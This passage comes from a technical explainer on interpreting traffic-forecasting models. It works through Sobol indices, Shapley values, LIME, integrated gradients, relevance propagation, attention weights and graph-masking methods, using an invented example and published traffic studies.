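If 100 more vehicles per hour usually come with a 3 km/h drop in current speed, changing both together takes today's flow to 4,100 vehicles per hour and the speed to 87 km/h. The forecast then falls from 50 to 43 km/h, compared with 46 km/h when only the flow changes. It is hard to decide which readings should change together and by how much. An analyst can estimate this from past days or from traffic theory. Laña and colleagues recommend using known relationships, such as the one among speed, flow and density, to set limits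 on data-driven models. The same relationships can rule out impossible test cases.

### Sobol indices

Changing one input at a time can also miss effects that appear only when two inputs change together. The table gives the invented model's forecasts in km/h for a current speed of 90.

| Upstream flow (vehicles per hour) | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 90 | 90 |
| 4,000 | 70 | 50 |

From the dry road with a flow of 3,000, the extra flow alone lowers the forecast by 20 km/h and rain alone doesn't change it, but together they lower it by 40 km/h. Tests that change one input at a time miss this combined effect. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) used both one-at-a-time tests, which are easy to interpret, and the more rigorous Sobol method.

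Sobol indices divide up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. The first-order index S is the share due to one input alone, and the total index T also includes every effect that the input has in combination with others. For flow, they are:

S = Var( E[f | u] ) / Var(f)

T = E( Var[f | all inputs except u] ) / Var(f)

Here E means the average and the vertical bar means "for a given value of". If the four cases in the table are equally likely, the average forecast is 75 km/h and the variance is 275. The forecast averaged over the weather is 90 km/h at the lower flow and 60 km/h at the higher one, and these two averages have a variance of 225. The first-order index for flow is 225/275, or 0.82. The same steps for rain give 25/275, or 0.09. The total indices are 0.91 for flow and 0.18 for rain, so half of rain's influence depends on its combination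 with flow.

These shares depend on the range of conditions as well as on the model. Rain would have no influence if flow never rose above 3,000, and would account for all the variation if flow were always 4,000. The indices are more useful for choosing or maintaining a model than for making decisions during a shift. A control centre could use them to find, for example, that its forecasts depend heavily on one group of detectors, which should then have priority for repairs.

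Calculating them for a deep traffic model takes a lot of computing. The usual sampling scheme needs N × (d + 2) runs for d inputs. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026), a study of wireless links between vehicles and roadside equipment, used N = 8,192. With that N, the English model's 77,688 inputs would require about 636 million runs. Grouping the inputs by detector, which gives 498 groups, would reduce this to about 4.1 million.

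A more basic obstacle is that standard Sobol indices assume independent inputs. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, point out that this assumption suits computer simulations, where an engineer can set each input freely, but inputs in large observational datasets are usually correlated. Their alternative follows local effects along many paths through the data and measures how much the results vary. In their tests, it ranked inputs much as two common importance measures did when correlations were mild, and more reliably when correlations were strong. It was also far faster.

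### Checking whether a model makes sense

Traffic managers know roughly how a road should respond to heavier flow or a growing queue, so they can check a model's sensitivities against that knowledge. Zhu and Apley note that a sensitivity measure can only describe the model it is given, however poor that model is. An accurate measure is therefore useful for finding faults, because it will show if the model has learned something absurd.

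Suppose a model forecasts faster traffic at a site whenever a queue upstream of it grows. This could be correct if an upstream bottleneck is holding vehicles back and leaving the road beyond it clear. But if the bottleneck is downstream and the queue has spread back past the site, a longer queue shouldn't make traffic there any faster. A model that forecasts this may have mislabelled detectors in its data, or may have learned from records in which long queues were usually about to clear. A traffic manager who knows the road could spot immediately whether the bottleneck is upstream or downstream, which an engineer alone might miss.

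To run the check, an analyst can write down the expected direction of each effect before looking at the results, then test the model on many past cases, changing several inputs together in realistic ways. If the forecast moves the wrong way in 40 of 1,000 cases, and all 40 involve the same detector, that detector is the first thing to check. If the 40 cases are scattered across the network, the model is a more likely cause. A sensitivity of zero can also be misleading. In the invented example, an analyst who tested the model at 2,500 vehicles per hour would wrongly conclude that it ignores rain.

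A faulty model may link places that have no influence on each other. *Structure-Guided Spatiotemporal Attention Graph Neural Network for Traffic Flow Prediction* (He, Li and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a rainstorm that causes congestion in two unconnected zones at once. A model trained on such days may use speeds in one zone to forecast the other. Its forecasts could be accurate during storms but wrong when a crash blocks one zone on a dry day. Lowering the input speeds in that zone alone would reveal the link. This unusual combination of inputs is worth testing because a crash could produce it.

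A model can pass these checks and still be inaccurate. It can respond in the right direction but far too strongly, or respond correctly to every input but start from a biased forecast.

### Studies of traffic models

Ou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Building trust for traffic flow forecasting components in intelligent transportation systems*, examined forecasts for an arterial road, an expressway and a freeway using six kinds of explanation, including partial dependence. They checked whether the explanations agreed with everyday traffic patterns and with one another. Their reason was that forecasting models will sometimes fail in long-term use, and operators need to find the cause quickly. However, they explained only ensembles of decision trees and used deep learning just for comparison.

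Work on deep models is less developed. In *Post-hoc Explanations for AI in Transport Planning*, Zhai (2023) observed that few explanation studies in transport dealt with complex deep learning models, and that the field had no standard measure for comparing how explainable different models are. Zhai, Guo and Sivakumar had proposed a measure for traffic prediction in 2022. According to He and colleagues, it combines sensitivity with correlation tests on partial dependence graphs. A single score would make models easier to compare, but partial dependence uses impossible input combinations when inputs are strongly correlated, as they are for traffic detectors. A control centre would also need to check a high score against traffic managers' understanding of the model before treating it as evidence that the model is clear.

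In separate work on detecting unusual traffic, Zhai tested what information a network's hidden layers contain. A second, simpler model predicted land use, the day of the week and the weather from a hidden layer alone, and its accuracy served as one score. Because a network can store information that hardly affects its output, Zhai added another score for how closely the first was related to the network's results. Sensitivity analysis tests for an effect on the output more directly, by changing the weather input and checking whether the output changes.

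In *Analyzing Deep Learning Models for Traffic Prediction*, Goh (2021) used derivatives to map which detectors mattered most to a graph-based model of Los Angeles traffic. The two methods, integrated gradients and SmoothTaylor, go beyond plain sensitivity by combining derivatives from many altered versions of the inputs to give each input a share of the forecast. Detectors along the US 101 highway and near junctions were among the most important, and those around Glendale were less so. Readings from the previous 5 to 15 minutes mattered more than older ones.

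Goh described these results as preliminary. The pattern is plausible, since US 101 carries heavy traffic towards a major interchange and short-term forecasts should depend on recent conditions. But Goh offered these reasons after seeing the maps, and a different map might have seemed just as reasonable. Predicting beforehand which detectors should matter would have been a stronger test.

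## Which inputs produced a particular forecast

Attribution divides the difference between one forecast and a reference value among the inputs. In the invented example, the model forecasts 100 km/h for a quiet, dry road and 50 km/h for today's conditions, so attribution divides the 50 km/h shortfall among upstream flow, rain and current speed. Sensitivity measures how much the forecast would change if an input changed from its present value. In this model, the forecast always changes by 1 km/h for each 1 km/h change in current speed. Current speed's share of the shortfall, however, varies from day to day. It is 10 km/h today and would be zero on a day when traffic was moving at the reference speed.

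### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payout among players according to what each adds. For a forecast, the players are the inputs. An analyst sets all of them to their reference values, switches them to today's values one at a time, and records how far the forecast moves at each step. An input's contribution depends on the order. If flow comes before rain, flow lowers the forecast by 20 km/h and rain lowers it by another 20. If rain comes first, it has no effect because flow is still at the threshold, and flow then lowers the forecast by 40. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders.

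| Order | Current speed | Upstream flow | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, flow, rain | −10 | −20 | −20 |
| Speed, rain, flow | −10 | −40 | 0 |
| Flow, speed, rain | −10 | −20 | −20 |
| Flow, rain, speed | −10 | −20 | −20 |
| Rain, speed, flow | −10 | −40 | 0 |
| Rain, flow, speed | −10 | −40 | 0 |
| **Average** | **−10** | **−30** | **−10** |

The general formula gives the same averages without listing every order:

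φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that doesn't contain i, and |S| is its size. The sum runs over all such sets. The term v(S) is the forecast when the inputs in S have today's values and the rest have their reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For flow, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains only speed, 1/6 when it contains only rain and 1/3 when it contains both. The corresponding changes in the forecast are −20, −20, −40 and −40. Multiplying each change by its fraction and adding the results again gives −30.

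A control centre could present the result as "50 km/h slower than a quiet, dry road: 30 for heavy upstream flow, 10 for rain and 10 for traffic that is already slower". This is easy to read, but managers could easily mistake it for advice. A diversion that cut the flow to 3,000 vehicles per hour would raise today's forecast by 40 km/h, not 30, because it would also remove the effect of the rain.

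### The reference case

The shares depend on what the analyst compares today with. The table explains the same 50 km/h forecast from four starting points.

| Reference case | Reference forecast | Speed | Flow | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, dry road (100 km/h, 3,000 vehicles per hour) | 100 | −10 | −30 | −10 |
| Quiet, wet road (100 km/h, 3,000) | 100 | −10 | −40 | 0 |
| Moderate traffic, dry (95 km/h, 3,500) | 85 | −5 | −15 | −15 |
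| Today's traffic, dry (90 km/h, 4,000) | 70 | 0 | 0 | −20 |

All of these answers are correct. The last one suits a traffic manager who wonders why the forecast is lower than yesterday's, when traffic was the same but the road was dry. But if the display leaves out the reference, the manager can't tell which comparison the numbers are based on.

Software often uses many reference cases, called a background set, and averages the results. With equal numbers of quiet dry and quiet wet cases, flow's share would be −35 and rain's −5. For explanations aimed at electricity grid operators, *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) used 500 past cases, selected to cover all seasons and a range of temperatures. A traffic control centre might prefer past cases from the same hour and type of day. Otherwise, the explanations could attribute every low forecast at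 5 pm mainly to the time of day, which the traffic manager already knows.

### Approximations

Calculating exact Shapley values requires a forecast for every possible set of inputs, which means 2ⁿ runs for n inputs. The invented model, with three inputs, needs eight runs, and a model with 20 inputs needs about a million. For the English model's 77,688 inputs, the number of runs has more than 23,000 digits. In practice, analysts use approximations. Many of these belong to the SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) family, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

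The simplest approximation uses a random sample of orders. Each order takes one run per input plus one for the reference case, so an order for the English model takes 77,689 runs, or 499 if the analyst switches all of a detector's readings together. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) pairs each random order with its reverse. When inputs interact only in pairs, the average of one order and its reverse is exact. This is true of the invented example, where only flow and rain interact. The order speed, flow, rain gives flow −20 and its reverse gives −40, so the average is −30.

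A sample without such pairs is less reliable. In the invented example, a single random order gives flow a share of either −20 or −40 km/h, with equal probability. Averaging over 100 independent orders reduces the standard error to 1 km/h. The shares add up to −50 km/h in every order, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual shares are accurate.

Other versions of SHAP use shortcuts. Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of input sets and estimates the shares by weighted linear regression. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees. Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through a neural network, but *Assessment of non-intrusive sensing in wall-bounded turbulence through explainable deep learning* (2025) notes that this method assumes independent inputs and a linear model. Deep traffic models are nonlinear, and their inputs depend on one another.

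### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple surrogate around one forecast. The software creates variations of today's inputs, runs the black box on each, and gives more weight to variations that are closer to today's case. It then fits a short linear formula to the results. Formally, it looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the weighted mismatch between the surrogate and the model f, π sets the weights, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

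LIME's surrogate depends on which variations the software creates. If these include both wet and dry cases, LIME can average their slopes into one that fits neither, as a partial dependence curve does. LIME's numbers are slopes rather than shares of the shortfall, so they don't add up to it.

In *Enhancing Traffic Congestion Forecasting with Explainable Deep Learning*, Ouhmidou, Nabou and Elikram (2026) applied LIME to a neural network trained on hourly traffic volumes from Interstate 94 in Minnesota. The inputs were calendar and weather data, without recent traffic readings. In the case they explained, the weekday and holiday status lowered the congestion forecast and precipitation raised it. The network accounted for about 61% of the variance in congestion, so some of its forecasts were well off. The paper also lists hour, day of the week, temperature and month as the leading factors overall.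 That ranking comes from a random forest (an average of many decision trees), so it can't show whether the neural network relied on the same factors.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients uses derivatives instead of switching inputs on and off. The analyst moves all inputs together in a straight line from the reference b to today's values x, and adds up each input's effect along the way:

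IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( b + t(x − b) ) dt

The inputs equal their reference values at t = 0 and today's values at t = 1. In the invented example, the flow at point t is 3,000 + 1,000t and the rain marker is t. The derivative for flow is −0.02 × (1 + t), which averages −0.03 along the line, so the 1,000 extra vehicles contribute −30. The derivative for rain is −0.02 × 1,000t, which averages −10. The rain marker rises by 1, so rain contributes −10. Current speed again contributes −10.

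The shares match the Shapley values here, although the line passes through states that were not in the training data, such as half a unit of rain. Computers approximate the integral with a few dozen or a few hundred points, each requiring one forward and one backward pass through the network. With thousands of inputs, this method takes much less computation than sampling orders. It needs a model with usable derivatives, which rules out decision trees.

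*Interpretable Machine Learning for Traffic Congestion Prediction* tested how the choice of reference case affects an explanation. Its neural network forecasts a daily congestion index for Alameda County, California, from weather, calendar and COVID-19 data. The researchers compared three references: zero for every input, the average of each input, and the past week. For the dates shown from before, during and after lockdown, the most important inputs and the direction of their effects stayed the same. The effects were generally largest with the zero reference and smallest with the past week. A display of the main factors and their direction would therefore have been more dependable than one with exact shares. But the index covers a whole county for a whole day, so the result may not apply to a 15-minute forecast at one junction.

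### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the forecast itself and works backwards. At each layer, a rule divides the amount that reached a unit, called its relevance, among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, then unit i in the layer below receives:

Rᵢ = Σ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (ε + Σ xₖwₖⱼ) ] × Rⱼ

Here x is a unit's value, w is a connection's weight, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from small losses to ε and the network's constant terms. According to *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), the calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, which would be fast enough for a control centre.

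Gates need a special rule. A common one assigns no relevance to the blending factor, even though that factor determines how relevance is split between the old value and the candidate. In the earlier example of a gated recurrent unit, the new value was 0.65, of which the old value supplied 0.60 and the candidate 0.05. If the new value has a relevance of 13, the old value receives 12 and the candidate receives 1.

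The same kind of rule can hide the effect of an input that multiplies another. Suppose an analyst treats the rain term in the invented model as a gate and counts the threshold as part of the flow term. The rule then assigns +90 to current speed, −40 to flow and 0 to rain. These values add up to the forecast of 50 km/h, but they do not show a traffic manager that rain doubled the effect of flow.

### Detectors that move together

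Suppose the invented road has a second detector that always shows the same upstream flow as the first, but the model doesn't use its readings. The second detector's share of the shortfall depends on how the analyst sets the inputs not yet switched to today's values.

Interventional Shapley values keep the missing inputs at their reference values, whatever the other detectors show. Changing the unused detector's reading never changes the forecast, so its share is zero. Conditional Shapley values instead estimate the missing inputs from the known ones. If either detector shows 4,000 vehicles per hour, the analyst can infer that the other would too. The method therefore gives flow's full effect to whichever detector comes first in the order. The table assumes that flow, speed and rain are otherwise unrelated.

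| Input | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Current speed | −10 | −10 |
| Detector used by the model | −30 | −13.3 |
| Unused duplicate | 0 | −13.3 |
| Rain | −10 | −13.3 |

The conditional shares for the two detectors total −26.7 rather than −30, and rain's share has grown, although neither the weather nor the model has changed. With two detectors, at least one comes before rain in two thirds of the orders, up from half with a single detector, so rain has its full effect of −20 more often.

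Which version to use depends on the question. An engineer checking whether a broken detector could have affected the forecast needs the interventional version, because a fault in the unused detector can't change the forecast. Someone deciding which detectors carry useful information about the road might prefer the conditional version. The danger of the conditional version for a traffic manager is that it can attribute the forecast to a detector that had no influence on it.

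Under the interventional version, two models can give the same forecast for every real traffic state and still have different explanations. If a second model averages the two detectors, its forecasts are identical to the first model's as long as the detectors' readings match, but each detector now has a share of −15. Retraining could shift the weight from one detector to the other without visibly changing the forecasts. A traffic manager might then find that the main input behind the evening queue forecast has changed overnight from one detector to its neighbour.

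Road data contain many such near-duplicates. Detectors a few hundred metres apart often record the same traffic, and readings from a single detector are also related. *Explainable AI for high-risk applications* (Doroshenko and Savchuk, 2025) reports correlations for 170 California detectors in the PeMS08 dataset. The correlation with occupancy, the share of time a vehicle is over the detector, was −0.75 for speed and 0.67 for flow. Interventional methods break these correlations, so, like some sensitivity measures, they rely on impossible combinations of inputs.

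Removing inputs one at a time can also understate their value, because the model can use a duplicate in place of the missing reading. Zhao and colleagues tested this with two noisy copies of the same signal. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, removing one at a time credited the pair with only about 50% of the value the model lost when both were missing. Their Shapley method credited the pair with 104%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. At a correlation of 0.20, the difference between the methods was too small to distinguish from noise. The data were artificial. The method also divides up the forecast's error, not the forecast itself, so it needs the actual outcome and couldn't explain a live forecast.

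A simple remedy is to treat detectors whose readings rise and fall together as one input. In the invented example, a single "upstream flow" group has a share of −30 under both versions and in both models. Grouping also suits traffic managers, who usually think about a stretch of road or a junction rather than individual loops. However, a group can hide one faulty detector, so engineers still need the figures for each detector.

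### Uses on traffic models

*What Lies Beneath* (2019), an early application by Barredo Arrieta, Laña and Del Ser, used explanation tools on random forests and recurrent networks trained on real traffic data. It found that models with the same accuracy score could use their inputs differently, with some relying on information that others ignored. An accuracy score alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing between models. Two equally accurate models are likely to fail in different circumstances if one depends mostly on the last reading and the other on the time of day.

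*TrafPS*, a visual tool described by Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), uses Shapley values to explain traffic forecasts. The team trained a deep network on two months of taxi trips in Chengdu, China. They divided the city into 38 × 36 cells and counted the taxis entering and leaving each cell every ten minutes. The network used the counts from the five most recent intervals, a total of 13,680 inputs. The tool's "region SHAP" measures how much the flow in one cell contributed to the forecast for another. "Trajectory SHAP" divides each cell's contribution equally among the trips that passed through it, then adds up each trip's shares across cells. For example, if a cell contributed 12 vehicles to a forecast and six trips passed through it, each trip would receive a share of two vehicles from that cell.

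In one case study, an analyst looked at 8:30 am on 1 October 2016, a public holiday. The model forecast congestion in the centre 20 minutes later, and the tool traced much of it to areas to the north and highlighted two routes. Feng and colleagues suggest that traffic managers could limit the flow from those areas. The tool doesn't provide enough evidence for that step, because the Shapley values describe what the model used, and taxis from the north might only have been a sign of a wider holiday pattern. Trajectory scores are also sums, so they tend to favour long trips through many cells.

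*Discovering the Precursors of Traffic Breakdowns Using Spatiotemporal Graph Attribution Networks* (Mo, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applied Shapley values to a graph neural network for part of Interstate 24 in Tennessee. The study divided four lanes into 0.1-mile sections and time into ten-second steps. The sections that most influenced a forecast were not always the nearest, and the lane beside a merging area appeared to be the main source of disturbances.

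This is plausible, since merging vehicles force others to brake or change lanes, but the evidence is weak. The data came from radar detectors, and a smoothing method filled in the values between them. Neighbouring sections therefore shared some measurements, so the way the explanation divided importance among them may be partly arbitrary. Mo and colleagues also name abrupt braking as a major factor, although their model used only flow, speed and density, not data on individual vehicles. They don't report testing whether the explanations matched the model.

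The Alameda County study shows how easily an attribution can be mistaken for an explanation of drivers' behaviour. For its other model, a support vector regression, Kernel SHAP linked higher fuel prices to more congestion after lockdown. The researchers suggest that people had switched from public transport to cars, but caution that they had no data on travel choices. Fuel prices and traffic may simply have risen together as restrictions ended, and Kernel SHAP would give the same attribution in either case.

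### Tests of fidelity

Deletion tests check fidelity directly. The analyst resets inputs to their reference values, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and watches how quickly the forecast changes. In the invented example, resetting flow first moves the forecast from 50 to 90 km/h in one step, while resetting current speed first moves it only to 60. An insertion test starts with all inputs at their reference values and restores the most important ones first.

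García-Sigüenza, Nanni and colleagues (2025), in *PruneGCRN*, give a pair of measures of this kind for graph models:

Fidelity = average of | f(all) − f(without the most important parts) |

Infidelity = average of | f(all) − f(only the most important parts) |

A good explanation has high fidelity and low infidelity. If flow is the only important part of the invented example, fidelity is |50 − 90| = 40. Infidelity is |50 − 80| = 30, which is a sign that flow alone doesn't account for the forecast. García-Sigüenza and colleagues note that other papers define these measures slightly differently, so scores are hard to compare across papers.

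A deletion score also needs a baseline. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026), hiding inputs in order of attributed importance worsened forecasts much faster than hiding them in random order. But random order is a weak baseline. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for weather and climate models, adds a comparison with inputs ranked by size. For traffic, a useful baseline would be a simple rule, such as hiding the latest readings from the nearest detectors first. An attribution method that does no better than this rule adds little to what a traffic manager would have guessed.

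Deletion also has a weakness, since resetting only some readings creates unrealistic traffic. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of AI in vehicles, favors a test called ROAD, which fills each gap with a noisy estimate based on the remaining inputs. The choice of replacement values can change the result. When Zhao and colleagues replaced deleted readings with averages, their Shapley rankings beat one-at-a-time removal in 26 of 27 runs on weather, electricity and currency data. The advantage disappeared when they used estimates based on the remaining inputs.

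Another option is to remove an input and retrain the model. The Alameda County researchers did this with leading factors such as the weekend marker, and accuracy fell substantially. This shows that the input held useful information, but not how much the original model relied on it, because the retrained model is a different one.

Randomisation checks whether an explanation depends on the model. The analyst replaces the trained weights with random numbers and repeats the explanation. If the result barely changes, it can't be describing what the model learned. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) recounts that some methods for image models failed this check and produced sensible-looking explanations of random networks. Traffic maps could fail in the same way. Integrated gradients multiplies each derivative by the input's distance from the reference, so a busy motorway can stand out largely because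 its readings are high. Repeating Goh's Los Angeles maps with random weights would show how much of US 101's prominence came from the trained model.

Repeating the explanation on the same forecast reveals sampling noise. Zhao and colleagues found little variation between repeats in eight of their nine combinations of dataset and model, but the ninth remained unstable. Software can make the display look steady by using the same random orders each time, but this hides the error. A control centre should test with different orders and increase the number of orders until the ranking of the leading factors stops changing.

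### When methods disagree

Faithful methods can disagree because they use different rules to divide the forecast among the inputs. The table compares four ways of explaining today's forecast of 50 km/h. Methods that need a reference use a dry night with a speed of 100 km/h and a flow of 2,000 vehicles per hour.

| Method | Speed | Flow | Rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | −10 | −30 | −10 | −50 |
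| Integrated gradients | −10 | −35 | −5 | −50 |
| Resetting one input at a time | −10 | −40 | −20 | −70 |
| Relevance propagation with rain as a gate | +90 | −40 | 0 | +50 |

Integrated gradients no longer matches the Shapley values because flow reaches the threshold of 3,000 only halfway along the straight line from night to today, where the rain marker is already at 0.5. Resetting one input at a time counts the joint effect of flow and rain twice, so the total exceeds the shortfall. All four methods give flow a much larger effect than rain, but the effect they give rain ranges from 0 to 20 km/h.

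On real traffic data, the differences between methods can be large. *DGExplainer* (Liu, Xie and Shen, 2025) compared ten methods, including its own form of relevance propagation, on a model that combines graph and recurrent layers. The table gives the results for two sets of California detectors. A higher fidelity score is better, and a lower stability score means the explanation changes less under small disturbances.

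| Method | Fidelity, PeMS04 | Fidelity, PeMS08 | Stability, PeMS04 | Stability, PeMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGExplainer | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| T-GNNExplainer | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| SubgraphX | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The best method on each dataset scored more than twice as high on fidelity as the worst. T-GNNExplainer came first on PeMS04 but third on PeMS08, so a method that does well on one network may not do as well on another. Plain sensitivity analysis beat five of the other nine methods on both datasets, so it is a sensible minimum standard for more elaborate methods. Liu and colleagues were testing their own method, and the scores measure agreement with the model, not usefulness to staff.

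When two methods disagree about which inputs produced a forecast, the analyst should first check whether they use the same reference and treat related detectors the same way. If they do, the analyst can reset the disputed inputs and see which method's ranking better predicts how the forecast changes. An explanation is most valuable when it reveals that the model is relying on something unreasonable, so sounding reasonable is not a good basis for choosing between them.

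Traffic managers have no time to compare explanation methods during a shift, so the centre has to do it beforehand. Staff could run two methods on several hundred past forecasts, including incidents and bad weather, and count how often both identify the same stretch of road as the main factor. If the methods usually agree on the stretch but not on the detector, the display should show only the stretch.

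## Explaining how a model uses neighbouring roads

A traffic manager who sees a low forecast for one stretch of road may want to know which other roads the forecast depends on. If it depends on a junction two miles upstream, the manager can check the cameras there. Attribution methods show this by dividing the forecast among the detectors' readings. Other methods examine the links that carry information between roads inside a graph neural network. Both usually present their results as maps, but attribution maps show each reading's share of the forecast, while the others show the links within the network.

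| Method | What it computes | What a map of it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | How much each neighbour counts when the model combines their states | Links shaded by weight at one step of the calculation |
| GNNExplainer | A small set of links that nearly reproduces one forecast | The few links that this forecast needs |
| GraphMask | A general rule for which links the model can do without | The links that remain under the rule |
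| Neural relational inference | The probability of a link between each pair of detectors | Arrows that change with traffic and may join distant roads |
| Learned gate | The share of a road's updated state that comes from its neighbours | Roads shaded by that share, but not which neighbours supplied it |

### Attention weights

A graph attention layer gives each neighbour a score e, based on the neighbour's state and the road's own. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

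αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σ exp(eₖ), summed over all neighbours k

Suppose a road's three neighbours, A, B and C, have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A map of these weights would draw the thickest line to A. But the layer multiplies each weight by the neighbour's state. If one number in that state is 0.1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.2 for C, then A contributes 0.07, B 0.22 and C 0.02. B contributes about three times as much as A, although its line on the map is much thinner.

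The weights add up to 1 even when the neighbours hardly matter. If only 5% of a road's updated state comes from its neighbours, neighbour A, with a weight of 0.67, contributes about 3% of that state.

There are also far too many attention weights to display individually. Li and colleagues' model of English trunk roads has two sets of 2,646 links, one for each direction along the road, and each link has a separate weight for each of the 32 numbers in a hidden state. The encoder's graph layer runs for twelve intervals and the decoder's for one, so one forecast for the network involves about 2.2 million weights. A readable map has to combine most of these into averages.

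### The dispute over attention

The argument over whether attention weights explain anything began among researchers who study language. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that the weights in models that classify texts often agreed poorly with importance measures based on derivatives, and that very different weights could often produce nearly the same output. Serrano and Smith (2019) removed the items with the highest weights and found that the weights did not reliably show which items affected the decision.

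Different weights can give the same output when neighbouring roads have the same state. Suppose roads A and B are close together and both have a state of 0.5. Weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B give a combined state of 0.5, and swapping the weights gives the same result. The forecast doesn't change, but the map highlights a different road.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the model did compute its output with the weights it had, and that an explanation need not be the only possible one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights one text at a time, whereas a trained model must use one procedure to produce the weights for every text. When they trained whole models to reach similar outputs with different weights, their success varied between datasets. They suggested first replacing the learned weights with equal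 ones. If accuracy doesn't fall, attention contributes little to the task and can't explain much.

*Beyond Attention* (Alisetti, Kalagi and Krishnagopal, 2025) replaced a traffic model's attention calculation with a fixed table of link strengths between roads, the same at all hours. Accuracy improved by at least 21% on taxi speeds in Shenzhen and 6% on detector data from Los Angeles. The new model could also link roads that were not neighbours, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. Still, it made these forecasts without recalculating link strengths at every step. The table is a limited explanation, because it treats influence between two roads as equal in both directions and doesn't show how that influence differs between rush hour and night.

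García-Sigüenza and colleagues (2025) treat attention in traffic models as a clue that can help with debugging but is not necessarily a causal explanation. They point out that training optimises attention to improve the forecast, not to inform people.

For a traffic manager, the critics have the better case. Attention weights correctly record one step in the calculation, but the manager needs to know whether conditions on the highlighted road affect the forecast. An analyst can test this by changing the readings from that road and running the model again.

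### Attention guided by a learned road graph

In August 2026, He and colleagues released a model meant to make attention more dependable by tying it to a fixed graph. In the first stage of training, the model learns a single set of one-way links between detectors, with a penalty for links that form loops. The second stage freezes this graph and trains the attention layers, with an extra loss term that rewards agreement between the attention and the graph.

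The researchers then compared the strongest 30% of links with the real road network. For 325 detectors in the San Francisco Bay Area, they report an overlap of 0.88 for the learned graph and 0.85 for attention. They say the graph was learned without geographic information, but one step of the first stage uses a table of which detectors the road network connects, so the road map did influence the training.

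The overlap is also less impressive than it sounds, because the strongest 30% of pairs amounts to about 31,700 pairs, while the road map has only 2,369 links. Even if every link on the map were among the strongest 30%, more than nine in ten of those pairs would not be linked on the map.

He and colleagues count it as a strength that two-way links rarely appear in the guided attention. But connected roads often influence each other, since vehicles carry conditions downstream while queues grow upstream. A traffic manager following a queue back from a crash would also need the upstream link.

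In the most revealing test, a random graph of the same density replaced the learned one. The table gives the average error for predictions one hour ahead, in miles per hour for the Bay Area and vehicles per five minutes for the other three California networks.

| Network | Learned graph | Random graph | No guiding graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | 2.38 | 2.39 | 2.83 |
| PeMS03 | 22.98 | 25.47 | 28.36 |
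| PeMS07 | 33.89 | 34.33 | 42.16 |
| PeMS08 | 24.91 | 25.92 | 30.22 |

The random graph produced about 98% of the improvement in the Bay Area and about 95% on PeMS07. Most of the gain on these two networks must therefore come from something other than knowing how roads influence one another, perhaps from the restriction on attention itself. The learned graph mattered more for 15-minute forecasts. On PeMS07, their error was 22.84 with the learned graph, 25.52 with no graph and 27.46 with the random one. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the arrows in the learned graph are right, especially for longer forecasts.

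### Searching for links the forecast can do without

GNNExplainer, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for the smallest part of the graph that still gives almost the same forecast. It assigns each link a number m between 0 and 1 and multiplies the information passing along the link by m. In a form suited to traffic forecasts, the search minimises:

[ f(all links) − f(links multiplied by m) ]² + β × Σ m

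The first term keeps the forecast close to the original. The second penalises every link that stays, so a larger β gives a smaller map. GNNExplainer can mask input features in the same way. Each forecast needs its own search, often with hundreds of model runs, which is slow for a display that refreshes every few minutes.

GraphMask, proposed by Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov in 2020, learns a general rule for explaining forecasts. At each graph layer, a small additional network determines whether to keep each link's information or replace it with a learned constant. This network is trained on many forecasts to keep as few links as possible while the model's outputs stay within a set tolerance. Once trained, it can explain a new forecast almost immediately. Because the same rule has to work for all forecasts, GraphMask is also less likely to find a set of links that reproduces a single forecast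 by accident.

Both methods can leave out a road that the model uses. Suppose the invented model uses the higher of two detector readings as its upstream flow, and both detectors read 4,000 vehicles per hour. Resetting either one alone to 3,000 leaves the forecast at 50 km/h, but resetting both raises it to 90 km/h. A search for the smallest set will keep one detector and drop the other, because either is enough to hold the forecast at 50 km/h. Which one it keeps may depend on the random numbers it started with.

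*Explainability techniques applied to road traffic forecasting using Graph Neural Network models* (García-Sigüenza, Llorens-Largo and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of such techniques to traffic. The researchers found that GraphMask had notably higher fidelity than the other methods they tried and let them discard up to 95% of the nodes, the points in the graph. According to Li and colleagues, the study also found that the model used simpler information when traffic flow was low and richer information as flow rose.

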